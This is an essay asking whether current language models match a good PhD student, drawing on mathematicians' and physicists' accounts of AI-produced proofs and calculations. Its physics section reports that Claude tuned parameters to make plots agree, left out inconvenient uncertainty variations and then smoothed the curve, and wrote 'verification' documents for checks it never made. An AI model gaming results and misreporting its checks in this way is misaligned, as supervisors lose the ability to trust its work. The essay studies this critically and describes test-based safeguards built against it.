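# Do current language models match a good PhD student in research judgement and continual learning?

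## What would it mean for a model to match a good PhD student?

Large language models learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and produce text, code and mathematics on request. Some now prove new theorems and run experiments, and people who supervise research disagree about whether such a model could do the work of a capable graduate student. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "PhD student" can mean someone who knows a subject thoroughly or someone whom an adviser can leave alone with a vague question for six months.

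### The dispute over "PhD-level"

The phrase "PhD level" became widely known in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first to feel like an expert in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. On the launch livestream, he spoke of "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his own company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything".

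Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and so competes with both men, answered in September. In an interview at the All-In Summit, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense. He objected mainly that the systems were inconsistent. They had some abilities at PhD level but could still make mistakes in school mathematics or simple counting if a question was phrased in an unlucky way. He said they also lacked continual learning, the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping what one learned earlier. He thought a system without these faults was five to ten years away and guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs. By June 2026 he had settled on the near end of that range. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said he expected artificial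 general intelligence around 2030, give or take a year, and that AI systems had become genuinely useful in people's work in 2026.

Altman had an interest in promoting his product and Hassabis in playing down a rival, and they were also talking about different things. Altman was describing what it is like to ask the model a question. OpenAI had made a much more careful version of that claim a year earlier, when it launched its model o1 in September 2024. It recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in chemistry, physics and biology. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 had beaten them, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some of the problems that a PhD ought to be able to solve.

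Doctorates are awarded for research, though, not for answering such questions. The official British description of the degree, reproduced in UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires new knowledge good enough to satisfy peer review, and the ability to design a project at the edge of a field and change the design when unforeseen problems arise. Holders should also be able to make sound judgements when the data are incomplete. The biologist Claus Wilke made much the same point against the marketing phrase in 2025, in a passage quoted by the blog FlowingData. He argues that a PhD doesn't require exceptional intelligence, but does require the ability to reflect on one's own thinking, maintain an accurate, up-to-date understanding of the topic, and cope with facts that hardly anyone has met before.

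### From the first year to the third

In an account published in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how graduate students' work changes as they progress. First-year theory students in his department (G1s) mostly take courses. Second-year students (G2s) get a well-defined project, often a follow-up to an earlier study, with familiar methods and more or less guaranteed success. The adviser can check the work and quickly see when the student has gone off track. From the third year on, projects are open-ended. Students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes find that the original question was the wrong one.

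Schwartz judged that models reached G1 on this scale around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any course at Harvard, and G2 that December, when he coached Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation. Altman had announced GPT-5 in August as a PhD-level expert, while Schwartz put the same model at the level of a first-year student. They may have been judging the same ability, since a program that can pass every graduate course will seem like an expert to anyone who asks it questions.

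The G2 verdict is based on one project, in one field, under one supervisor. He also forecast that models would reach the PhD or postdoc level around March 2027, which by his own account is a blunt extrapolation. He thought models still lacked "taste", a sense of which research directions might be fruitful before anyone has tried them.

The mathematician Terence Tao had already made this comparison in September 2024, when he likened working with o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, adding in parentheses that it was a "static simulation" of one. In *Terence Tao*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Chris Nicholson (2026) set the remark about mediocrity beside Tao's opinion of March 2026 that models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. The later opinion is much more favourable about the models' usefulness, but it doesn't change the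 description "static", which concerns whether the student learns from experience over several months.

A good PhD student is therefore a capable graduate researcher, from about the third year, who can take an open-ended project forward with ordinary tools and an adviser. The definition starts at about the third year because that is when Schwartz's guarantee of success ends. "Capable" excludes prodigies. The definition includes an adviser because PhD students have one. The *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020) from QAA, the agency that oversees quality in British universities, describes the traditional PhD as an apprenticeship. A model could therefore meet this standard if it needed an occasional conversation with a professor, but not if it needed a professor to find its errors hour by hour. The year count is based on American programs, and students in the many British doctorates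 that begin with research may reach the same stage sooner.

The definition concerns the student's work, but a doctorate also produces a researcher. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Phillip Isola (2026) tells his students at MIT that people will take about as long as ever to become experts in a subject, and that society will want human experts however clever machines become. A model that matched the student's work would not refute that argument.

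### The abilities to compare

An open-ended project requires several abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others. The simplest is solving a set problem, where someone else has chosen the question, has reason to think it has an answer, and will recognise that answer. Checking one's own work is a separate skill, since a person or program that produces a correct proof can later produce a wrong one with equal confidence. *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), written by a collective of geometers, warns students that mathematics from AI "can be wrong while sounding perfectly convincing".

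Research judgement means deciding what to work on, what to try next, what a result shows, and whether one's own work is right. It does not include solving a problem once it has been chosen. Research taste is the part of judgement used to pick worthwhile questions and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. Designing and interpreting experiments means deciding what to vary, how much of the budget to risk on a pilot, and whether a surprising number reflects a real effect or a bug. Choosing questions is probably the hardest of these abilities to test, because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

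To measure learning over time, a tester has to give the same student or model a series of related tasks and see whether the tenth goes better because of the first nine. The tester then has to check whether the student or model still retains what it learned from the early ones.

The abilities that matter most in a student are also changing. The geometers tell doctoral students that, because AI now solves a number of technical problems, thesis topics may become more open-ended and expectations of independence, creativity and breadth will probably rise. They advise supervisors to consider whether AI could quickly solve a problem before giving it to a student, much as they would check the recent literature. If other fields change in the same way, skill at set problems will matter less in judging who is a good student, and a model's strength at them will be weaker evidence that it matches one.

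### What a model is, and what surrounds it

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns the text it receives into the text it produces. To set the weights, the program predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents over and over, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on problems with checkable answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Hassabis said in an interview in Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, "These systems don't learn after you finish training them."

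Whatever a released model learns on the job normally has to reach it as text. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and in-context learning is adapting to that text without any change to the weights. Suppose that a laboratory's detector drifts in the afternoons. A student who discovers this will plan around it for years, but a model can do so only while the discovery remains in its context window. After that, it needs a memory system, which is software that writes the fact down and puts it back in the context window at the right moment.

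Most research use involves an agent, which is a model working in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the context window, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The surrounding software, with its tools, notes and standing instructions, is called the harness. The harness can matter a great deal, so a model's name alone doesn't fully describe what was tested. Schwartz found that "the real phase transition" came when he left web chat for a harness with access to files and a command line. A benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems and people can attempt the same tasks.

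### How the comparison can mislead

If an agent solves a certain kind of research problem once in fifty tries on average, its chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is $1-(1-0.02)^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. A press release about that success would be accurate, but it would give readers almost no idea of what to expect on the next problem.

Repeated attempts can raise a model's score substantially, as OpenAI's figures for o1 show. On the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for American school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent with a single attempt at each problem, 83 per cent when the consensus of 64 attempts counted as its answer, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Allowing many attempts is fair if the system chooses among them itself and the evaluation accounts for the computation used. The results are misleading if a person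 chooses, because recognising the good attempt is a large part of research judgement. Schwartz makes this complaint about several "AI scientist" systems, whose successes seemed to him to come from running hundreds or thousands of trials and calling the best one interesting.

The remedy is to fix the list of problems beforehand and report every outcome. Joseph Howlett's (2026) *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported in June that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions right in the second round of First Proof, a test built from research-level mathematics. *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a post on the researcher's blog The Infinitesimal, does the same on a smaller scale. In two cases out of 18, the models found a very effective approach that the writer had not thought of, but they also made many elementary mistakes. Records of human work are selective too, since failed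 student projects seldom become papers.

A finished paper also doesn't show who picked the problem, gave a hint, noticed the wrong formula or decided when to stop. Students get this kind of help too, so the fact that a model had help proves little without a record of how much. The software researcher Daniel Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, asserts that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. If he is right, some theses can now be produced without an expert, which would be a striking fact about the models but would also make a thesis poor evidence of anybody's ability. According to the QAA, British universities examine candidates in person as well as on paper, and the geometers at Proofs and Prompts want that examination to establish that the student has full command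 of every new result.

A comparison can underrate a model if the people it is compared with are stronger than a good PhD student. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of taste in experimental research, bases its human standard on 24 people with directly relevant experience, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to spend between four and 16 hours studying the field before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. This is a sensible way to test whether models rival specialists. A model that beats this standard is very likely better than a good third-year student, but one that falls short may be too, because the student would have less experience and only one attempt.

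*TasteVal* at least holds time and computing power equal. Many test reports don't give enough detail for readers to tell whether this was done. In an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that only 49 gave any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models in chemistry and biology, developers should state the human participants' fields, their pay, the time they had, and any important difference between their test and the model's. Even with full disclosure, testers have to choose what to hold equal. If a person and a model each get eight hours, the model will get through more work, because it writes far faster and can run in many copies. If they get equal money, the result depends on the price of computing. A test that fits into a day also leaves out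 the months over which a student improves, which is where Hassabis thinks models fall short.

Altman's "anything" also makes the comparison uneven. GPQA Diamond spans chemistry, physics and biology, and hardly anyone holds a doctorate in all three. A single model compared with specialists in every field will win on a breadth that no student has or needs. Hassabis's demand for PhD-level performance across the board has the opposite problem, because it holds models to a standard that a good polymer chemistry student would fail despite being reliable within that field. It makes more sense to compare models and students one field at a time, and to be wary of applying a result from mathematics, where a proof can settle the matter, to a laboratory science.

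PhD students increasingly write with AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all US dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI-written text before 2023 and some in 29 per cent of the dissertations filed in 2026, though fewer than 5 per cent of that year's dissertations disclosed any use of AI. AI-written prose is weak evidence that AI supplied the ideas, but the "ordinary tools" of a good PhD student now include language models, so an experiment has to specify whether its human participants may use them. *TasteVal* barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, which is the right rule for measuring unaided human judgement. A professor with one place to fill, however, is choosing between a model she directs herself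 and a student who directs one.

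## Can models solve the research problems a supervisor would set?

Supervisors often start a new student on a question that is open but probably not very hard. Combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, has plenty of these, because a paper that introduces a new quantity usually raises more questions than its author has time to think about. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, regarded such papers as a good source of problems for beginners. In the spring of 2026 he gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions from one such paper.

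### A thesis chapter in two hours

The paper, by Melvyn Nathanson, is about sums of whole numbers. For a set $A$ of $k$ different whole numbers, the sumset $A+A$ is the set of all sums of two numbers in $A$, including each number plus itself. For $\{0,1,2\}$ the sumset is $\{0,1,2,3,4\}$, which has five members, and for $\{0,1,3\}$ it has six. The size always lies between $2k-1$ and $k(k+1)/2$, and every size in that range occurs for some set. Nathanson asked how large the numbers in $A$ have to be before all these sizes occur. He had proved that numbers below $2^k$ are enough, and wondered whether a smaller limit would do.

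Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, reports that the model thought for 17 minutes and 5 seconds and produced a limit that grows only like $k^2$. For a set of 20 numbers, $2^k$ is over a million and $k^2$ is 400, though the actual limit is some fixed multiple of $k^2$. No limit can grow more slowly than $k^2$. If the numbers in $A$ run up to $N$, their sums run up to $2N$, so there are at most $2N+1$ different sums. The largest sumset has $k(k+1)/2$ different sums, so $N$ must grow at least as fast as $k^2$.

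Nathanson and the model both essentially combined a Sidon set, in which different pairs always have different sums, with a run of evenly spaced numbers, whose sums mostly coincide. Changing the proportions changes the size of the sumset. Nathanson's Sidon set is in effect the powers of 2, which grow very fast, while the model used a well-known kind whose numbers grow more slowly. Gowers thinks this swap is obvious only after rewriting Nathanson's argument in these terms. He couldn't tell whether the model had done that.

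Gowers then asked about sums of $h$ numbers instead of two, and was much less hopeful. For larger $h$, mathematicians have no complete description of which sizes occur. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked one out for large $k$ during an undergraduate summer programme, but his sets contained numbers that grew exponentially with $k$. After 16 minutes and 41 seconds the model had reduced this to exponential growth in a little more than $\sqrt{k}$. Gowers asked it to try for a polynomial limit, one that grows like a fixed power of $k$ for each $h$. The model took about 23 minutes to find an argument and check a couple of technical statements. Including two write-ups in the form of preprints, this harder part took just under two hours.

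Gowers says his own mathematical input was zero. He chose the paper, asked the model for the next improvement, told it to check the statements it had flagged, and requested the write-ups. He left Rajagopal to check the general proof, and Rajagopal thought it was almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas.

Besides checking, Rajagopal chose the question that the proof would depend on. His construction relied on series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, and he asked the model, through Gowers, whether any other sets had similar sumset sizes but much smaller numbers. He knew the construction best, but he had no idea whether such sets existed or how to start looking for them, and the model answered the question.

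In the series 1, 4, 16, 64, four copies of any term add up to the next one. Rajagopal could calculate how much coincidences like this reduce the number of distinct sums, but because they link every term to the next, the terms must grow exponentially. The model linked numbers in separate pairs instead. It started with a set of fairly small numbers whose short sums never coincide, which mathematicians have long known how to build, and included four times each number in the set as well. Each starting number now forms a coincidence with its own multiple, and no number in the set is more than four times the largest starting number. The new set has about half as many of these coincidences as the series, but the loss of sums still follows the same kind of formula, and most of Rajagopal's proof carries over almost unchanged.

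Rajagopal called the model's first improvement a routine modification of his work. He wrote that he would have been very proud to come up with the idea for the second after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was "completely original". Gowers compared the result to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He didn't think it was amazing, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's work. But to find it, a student would have had to understand a difficult paper, look for places where the argument was wasteful, and learn several algebraic techniques.

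On Schwartz's scale this is work for a second-year student, except that nobody could guarantee success. Gowers concluded that supervisors can no longer train beginners on gentle problems if a model will solve them within hours, although beginners can use models too. He was less sure about mathematics outside combinatorics. Combinatorics tends to start from a question, while people in other areas often start from a set of related ideas and see where they lead. That requires telling interesting observations from dull ones, and he didn't know how well models would do it.

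### From a single prompt to months of guidance

OpenAI announced much bigger results on 1 August 2026. An internal version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI selected the ten. The model found the arguments, using roughly 2,000 dollars' worth of computation, and people used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, takes the 2,000 dollars to be the price per problem. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid for without getting a solution.

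By October OpenAI had published papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000, which gives a success rate of 9 per cent, or 6 per cent counting only the problems that OpenAI described as fully solved. These were major open problems, and few supervisors would give a student even one of them, though either rate would be poor on easier first problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and corrected 14 others, and 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof.

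Most of these results required little human effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The user doesn't have to be a mathematician either. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, got a solution to a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro.

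Computer scientists were also surprised that month, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two conjectures about how fast certain problems can be solved. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps respectively, and most of the field believed that neither exponent could be lowered, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The paper lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, a saving far too small to help a programmer.

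An internal Claude model produced the proof, and Anthropic sent it to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. They simplified it, supplied missing citations, removed its reliance on random choices and extended it to further problems.

They also already knew the approach. Earlier research had shown that both problems reduce to computing a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The new algorithm takes a fast multiplication method from 1982 and leaves out the operations that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other multiplication methods and failed. So had one of her doctoral students, Shyan Akmal, whose notes had been untouched since March 2023. The model applied the approach to the 1982 method, which has the right structure, and it worked. Vassilevska Williams has since argued that two prompts to a released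 Claude model, with Akmal's notes and the 1982 paper attached, would have been enough. This is about the closest thing in the record to a direct comparison with a doctoral student, and the student had the right idea before the model did but had not found the right method to try it on.

A person played a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain zeros of a particular function all lie on a single line. These zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that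 several independently written programs accept the proof.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on this problem. He noticed that two quite different ideas came together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the analogous situation for the real problem. By his own account, Claude then far outpaced him in mathematics he had not mastered. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a journalist contrasted these months of expert guidance with the single prompts of October. This result is the most impressive of the group, but because Claude had that guidance, it is also the weakest evidence of what a model can do alone.

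### Which mathematics suits a model

In August, before most of this had happened, Gowers found it odd that models had solved almost all of their famous problems with counterexamples, meaning single objects for which a general claim fails. In May an OpenAI model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and in July Alpöge had presented Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Epoch AI records. The two August results that Gowers thought most striking were also constructions. Models could also prove difficult theorems, but their best theorems were not as strong as their best counterexamples.

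Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, doubts that models have any special affinity for statements of the form "there exists". Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two geometries of a certain type that differ about as much as two such geometries can. The two results have almost the same logical form, that for every $n$ certain objects exist, but everybody calls Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example. Almost any proof also involves finding something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work, so a model that was good at existence problems in general ought to be good at theorems too.

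He suspects that the explanation lies in how one searches for an example. Models know an enormous amount of mathematics and work very fast, so they can try many things that fail. This helps when the method is to go through the standard examples, or to pick an object at random and show that it probably works. Other methods require a sense of whether one is getting anywhere. A mathematician may make a guess, work out why it fails and guess again, or leave most of the object unspecified and fill it in as the proof requires.

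Gowers calls the sense of which approaches are worth trying a "nose". Suppose that a proof takes 12 steps and there are ten things to try at each. A blind search has $10^{12}$ combinations to cover, while someone who can tell which three of the ten are worth trying has only $3^{12}$, or about half a million. He thought that models hadn't quite developed this sense. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often said it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without progress. Published proofs may be poor training for this sense because they leave out the dead ends. Models can also search so many possibilities that they have less need to learn to be selective.

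Gowers said he would change his mind and be confident that a model had cleared the hurdle if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The new bound was far better than the old ones, the method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and a flurry of further work followed. More generally, he would look for methods that are new and hard to find by accident but seem natural in hindsight.

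Gowers's description of the record went out of date within two months. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems of October, or 21 per cent. Gowers was describing the most famous results, but those changed too. One of the October papers proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, ruling out zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to before, and a proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. Both are theorems about every zero of a function rather than counterexamples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), argues that until then one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance.

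His explanation has held up better. The refutations of the 3SUM and shortest-paths conjectures are counterexamples in his sense, because people had good reason to believe the conjectures and trying a known approach on one more case refuted them. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is another such counterexample. It refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that a basic problem in logic needs exponential time. Anthropic reported that people understood "some parts" of the text, so it is too early to say whether the method is surprising or merely long.

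The partial Riemann result comes nearest to a second cap-set proof. Experts have worked through it, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said no one had imagined proving it without also getting the full hypothesis. But the model's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds more like wide knowledge than a new way of thinking, and some of the "nose" was probably Alpöge's. The full proof may contain the surprise that Gowers was waiting for, but mathematicians will have to understand it before they can tell.

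### A working mathematician's week

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, estimated in the same August that models had sped up his research by no more than about 15 per cent (Pixton, 2026, *Large Language Models in Math*). They saved him time on code, diagrams and literature searches, but he had never spent much time on those. His work is limited by how well he understands the mathematics, which depends mostly on how long he has spent thinking about it.

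He found models good at what he calls sanity checking. When he reaches a statement he isn't sure of, he writes it out in full for the model, takes a break, and then checks whether it has found a simple counterexample or a standard proof. Models were poor explainers, because their summaries of papers tended to be either bloated or so compressed that they were wrong. They also had not been particularly useful for solving his problems. He admired the famous results, but thought they obscured how rarely models succeed on problems that there is reason to think are hard. Many of his own problems also take the form "come up with a good formula for X", where nobody has a statement to prove or disprove until the work is nearly done.

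In one attempt, Pixton asked a model to prove a statement he cared about, using an approach he suggested. The model returned a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation he hadn't made. The other three depended on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to fix them before replacing all three steps with a better argument of his own. He thinks he would have been better off taking the observation and ignoring the rest.

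This is one person's account, and he says such experiences are highly idiosyncratic. He was also using models that newer ones have since surpassed. The October figures support him on one point, since even a stronger model failed on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI posed. They don't show how a current model would do on his kind of question, because a release of solved problems favours questions with a definite answer.

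### What a supervisor can infer

If a PhD student had written the chapter that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced, the student must have read Rajagopal's paper closely, seen where it was wasteful and judged that the waste was worth some weeks of work. A supervisor could reasonably expect the student to do this again with a paper that nobody had pointed out. There is much less reason to expect this of the model, because Nathanson had asked the question, Gowers had chosen it and Rajagopal had isolated the hard part. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, models can now get from a well-posed question to its proof at least as well as a good PhD student, and often far better. That is a large part of a doctorate, but a supervisor also hopes that the student will eventually come up with the questions.

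People also disagree about what counts as finishing a problem. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, and that the recent AI proofs are not. That seems too strict as a definition, since a hard-to-read proof doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less true. But it is quite an ordinary standard for doctoral work, where examiners expect candidates to explain why their theorem holds. With the 3SUM result, Alman and Vassilevska Williams did most of the work of making the argument understandable to others.

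The successes also depend on how easily someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When a model can write its proof in Lean, a computer rejects the bad attempts, so it hardly matters how many there were. Few other sciences have anything comparable, and even in mathematics much of the daily work is never written in Lean. Pixton's three lemmas came with no such check, and it took him days to find out that he couldn't use them.

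## Can a model be trusted to check its own work over a whole project?

Theoretical physicists can rarely check their work with a Lean proof. A long calculation in particle physics depends on approximations that somebody has to justify, and a bad approximation can still produce a smooth, believable curve. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through such a calculation from beginning to end. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes in unusual detail what went wrong.

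### Two weeks and 110 drafts

When an electron collides with a positron, its antimatter counterpart, they produce a spray of particles. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a single number, the C-parameter, and have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. At one value the curve has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations give nonsensical results. Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction for this point. The problem was at the level of a second-year student. Physicists knew in principle how to solve it, and Schwartz was confident that he could solve it himself and so check every step.

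He first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then coached Claude as he would a talented student. His rules let him send only text prompts, and he could not edit Claude's files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on what GPT and Gemini had written. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drew up a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote up each task in a separate file so that it could look up the results later instead of keeping them all in its context window.

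Claude needed supervision from the start. Halfway through the 14 tasks of the first stage, it said it was ready for the second. But by the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written 20 pages with equations, plots and references, and the theory seemed to agree with the simulations. The draft looked professional at first, but not when Schwartz read it closely.

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ. The worst case was a plot with an uncertainty band. Predictions like this depend on several energy scales that the physicist has to choose, and the standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to vary those scales and see how far the curve moves. Claude left out one group of variations because they moved the curve too far, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

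The paper began with a more serious error, in the factorization formula on which everything else depended. A factorization formula splits a collision into parts that physicists can calculate separately, such as the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation between them. Claude had copied this one unchanged from a different physical system. It looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first too. He needed hours to identify the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles, which Claude did correctly.

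Claude also reported checks that it hadn't made. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to simpler known results, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It also asserted that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy, but a proper derivation gives the square of a momentum. When Claude did look for mistakes, it tended to stop after finding one, so Schwartz had to repeat the request until it found no more. The central formula was still wrong when Claude stopped finding errors.

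The other models helped, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Schwartz took agreement among all three models as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them could resolve a stray $\log(4\pi)$, which a standard convention for removing infinities should have eliminated.

The paper came out on 5 January 2026, after more than 110 drafts. It contains a new factorization theorem and predictions that experimenters can test. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI.

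### What he would have expected of a student

Schwartz says that he would also have had to check everything in a first project with a graduate student, and that the standard cross-checks find bugs in students' work just as they did in Claude's. Claude didn't think of these checks unprompted either, but once he named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how to do it might take two weeks. He says no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

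An adviser has time to check each step of a beginner's work because the beginner is slow, and can tell where to look from where the beginner hesitates. Claude's draft came quickly and showed no hesitation, so the adviser had neither advantage. Adjusting the plots was also more serious than introducing a bug. In most departments, a student who left out an inconvenient source of uncertainty and then made the curve look better would be in serious trouble, while a student who borrowed a formula that didn't apply would be corrected, probably with some sympathy from a professor who had missed the error too.

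### When a test can replace the supervisor

In his blog post *Code* (16 May 2026), the University of Texas physicist Jacques Distler was only moderately impressed by Claude Opus 4.7's physics. But he was pleasantly surprised when Claude answered a technical question by saying that it didn't know and that guessing would only waste his time, which no language model had told him before.

Distler was much more impressed by Claude's programming. He had it modernise two programs that came with extensive tests, and it did very well. Where no test existed, it could go badly wrong. Once, when the code needed a copy of some text, Claude used a command that converts the text to another encoding instead of copying it. This crashed on unusual characters such as the mathematical letter 𝔸. Distler had to tell Claude not to do that, and to write tests for such characters.

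In a comment four days later, Distler reported that his collaborator Andreas Karch had been trying to get Claude to evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams, the pictures physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Distler called the results "nothing short of hopeless". He found this remarkable because software has been able to do such calculations for decades, and any second-year graduate student can do them too. He planned to do the whole computation himself. His comment doesn't give the version of Claude or the prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the failure was due to the model's ability or the lack of a good harness.

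By September, results on the same kind of work were very different. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, had challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old subfield that seemed too large to do. His *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) reports that Claude did it within about a month. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity in November.

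Schwartz, meanwhile, had stopped relying on the model's claims. Over the summer, he and Claude built a toolkit of programs for exact calculations. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a division of labour designed to address the failures of December. Claude plans the calculation, chooses the programs and writes new ones where necessary. The programs compute every number and symbol, and "no result rests on the model's judgment".

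The clearest example is a set of 30 Feynman integrals, the integrals behind the diagrams. An exact formula for one of them is hard to find but easy to test, because a separate numerical method can evaluate the integral to as many digits as anyone likes. Call the proposed formula $F$ and the separately computed value $I$. The toolkit accepts $F$ only if

$$\frac{|F(s_k)-I(s_k)|}{|I(s_k)|}<10^{-30}$$

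at every test point $s_k$, and none of these points may have played any part in deriving the formula. The two values therefore have to agree to about 30 digits in places where nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit. A curve that Claude had smoothed by hand would fail at once. An error common to both sides of the comparison could still slip through, so the numerical value comes from a separate calculation, and another program checks that the integral really corresponds to its diagram. Fifteen of the integrals already had published answers, which Schwartz used only for a final comparison, and all fifteen agreed. He found no earlier solution for the other fifteen.

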